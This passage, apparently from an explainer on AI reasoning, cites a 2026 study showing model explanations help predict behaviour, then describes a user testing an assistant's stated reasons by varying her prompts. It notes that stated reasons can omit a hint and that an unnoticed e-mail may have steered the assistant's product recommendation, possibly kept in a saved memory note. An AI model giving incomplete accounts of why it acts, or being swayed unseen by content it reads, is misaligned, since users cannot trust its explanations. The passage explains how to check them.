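Even so, stated reasons are worth reading. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models tried to predict what another model would do, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. People may be worse than these predictors at using explanations, or more easily persuaded by them. But a stated reason can leave out a hint and still describe much of what the model usually responds to.

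Leila could therefore treat the assistant's three reasons as guesses to test. She could ask again in a new chat with a different battery requirement, and then with an irrelevant detail of about the same length. She would have to repeat each version a few times, because chat assistants often answer the same question differently. The e-mail is harder to test, because she has no reason to suspect it. Even if she suspected it and deleted it, the assistant might already have saved a note about the brand.
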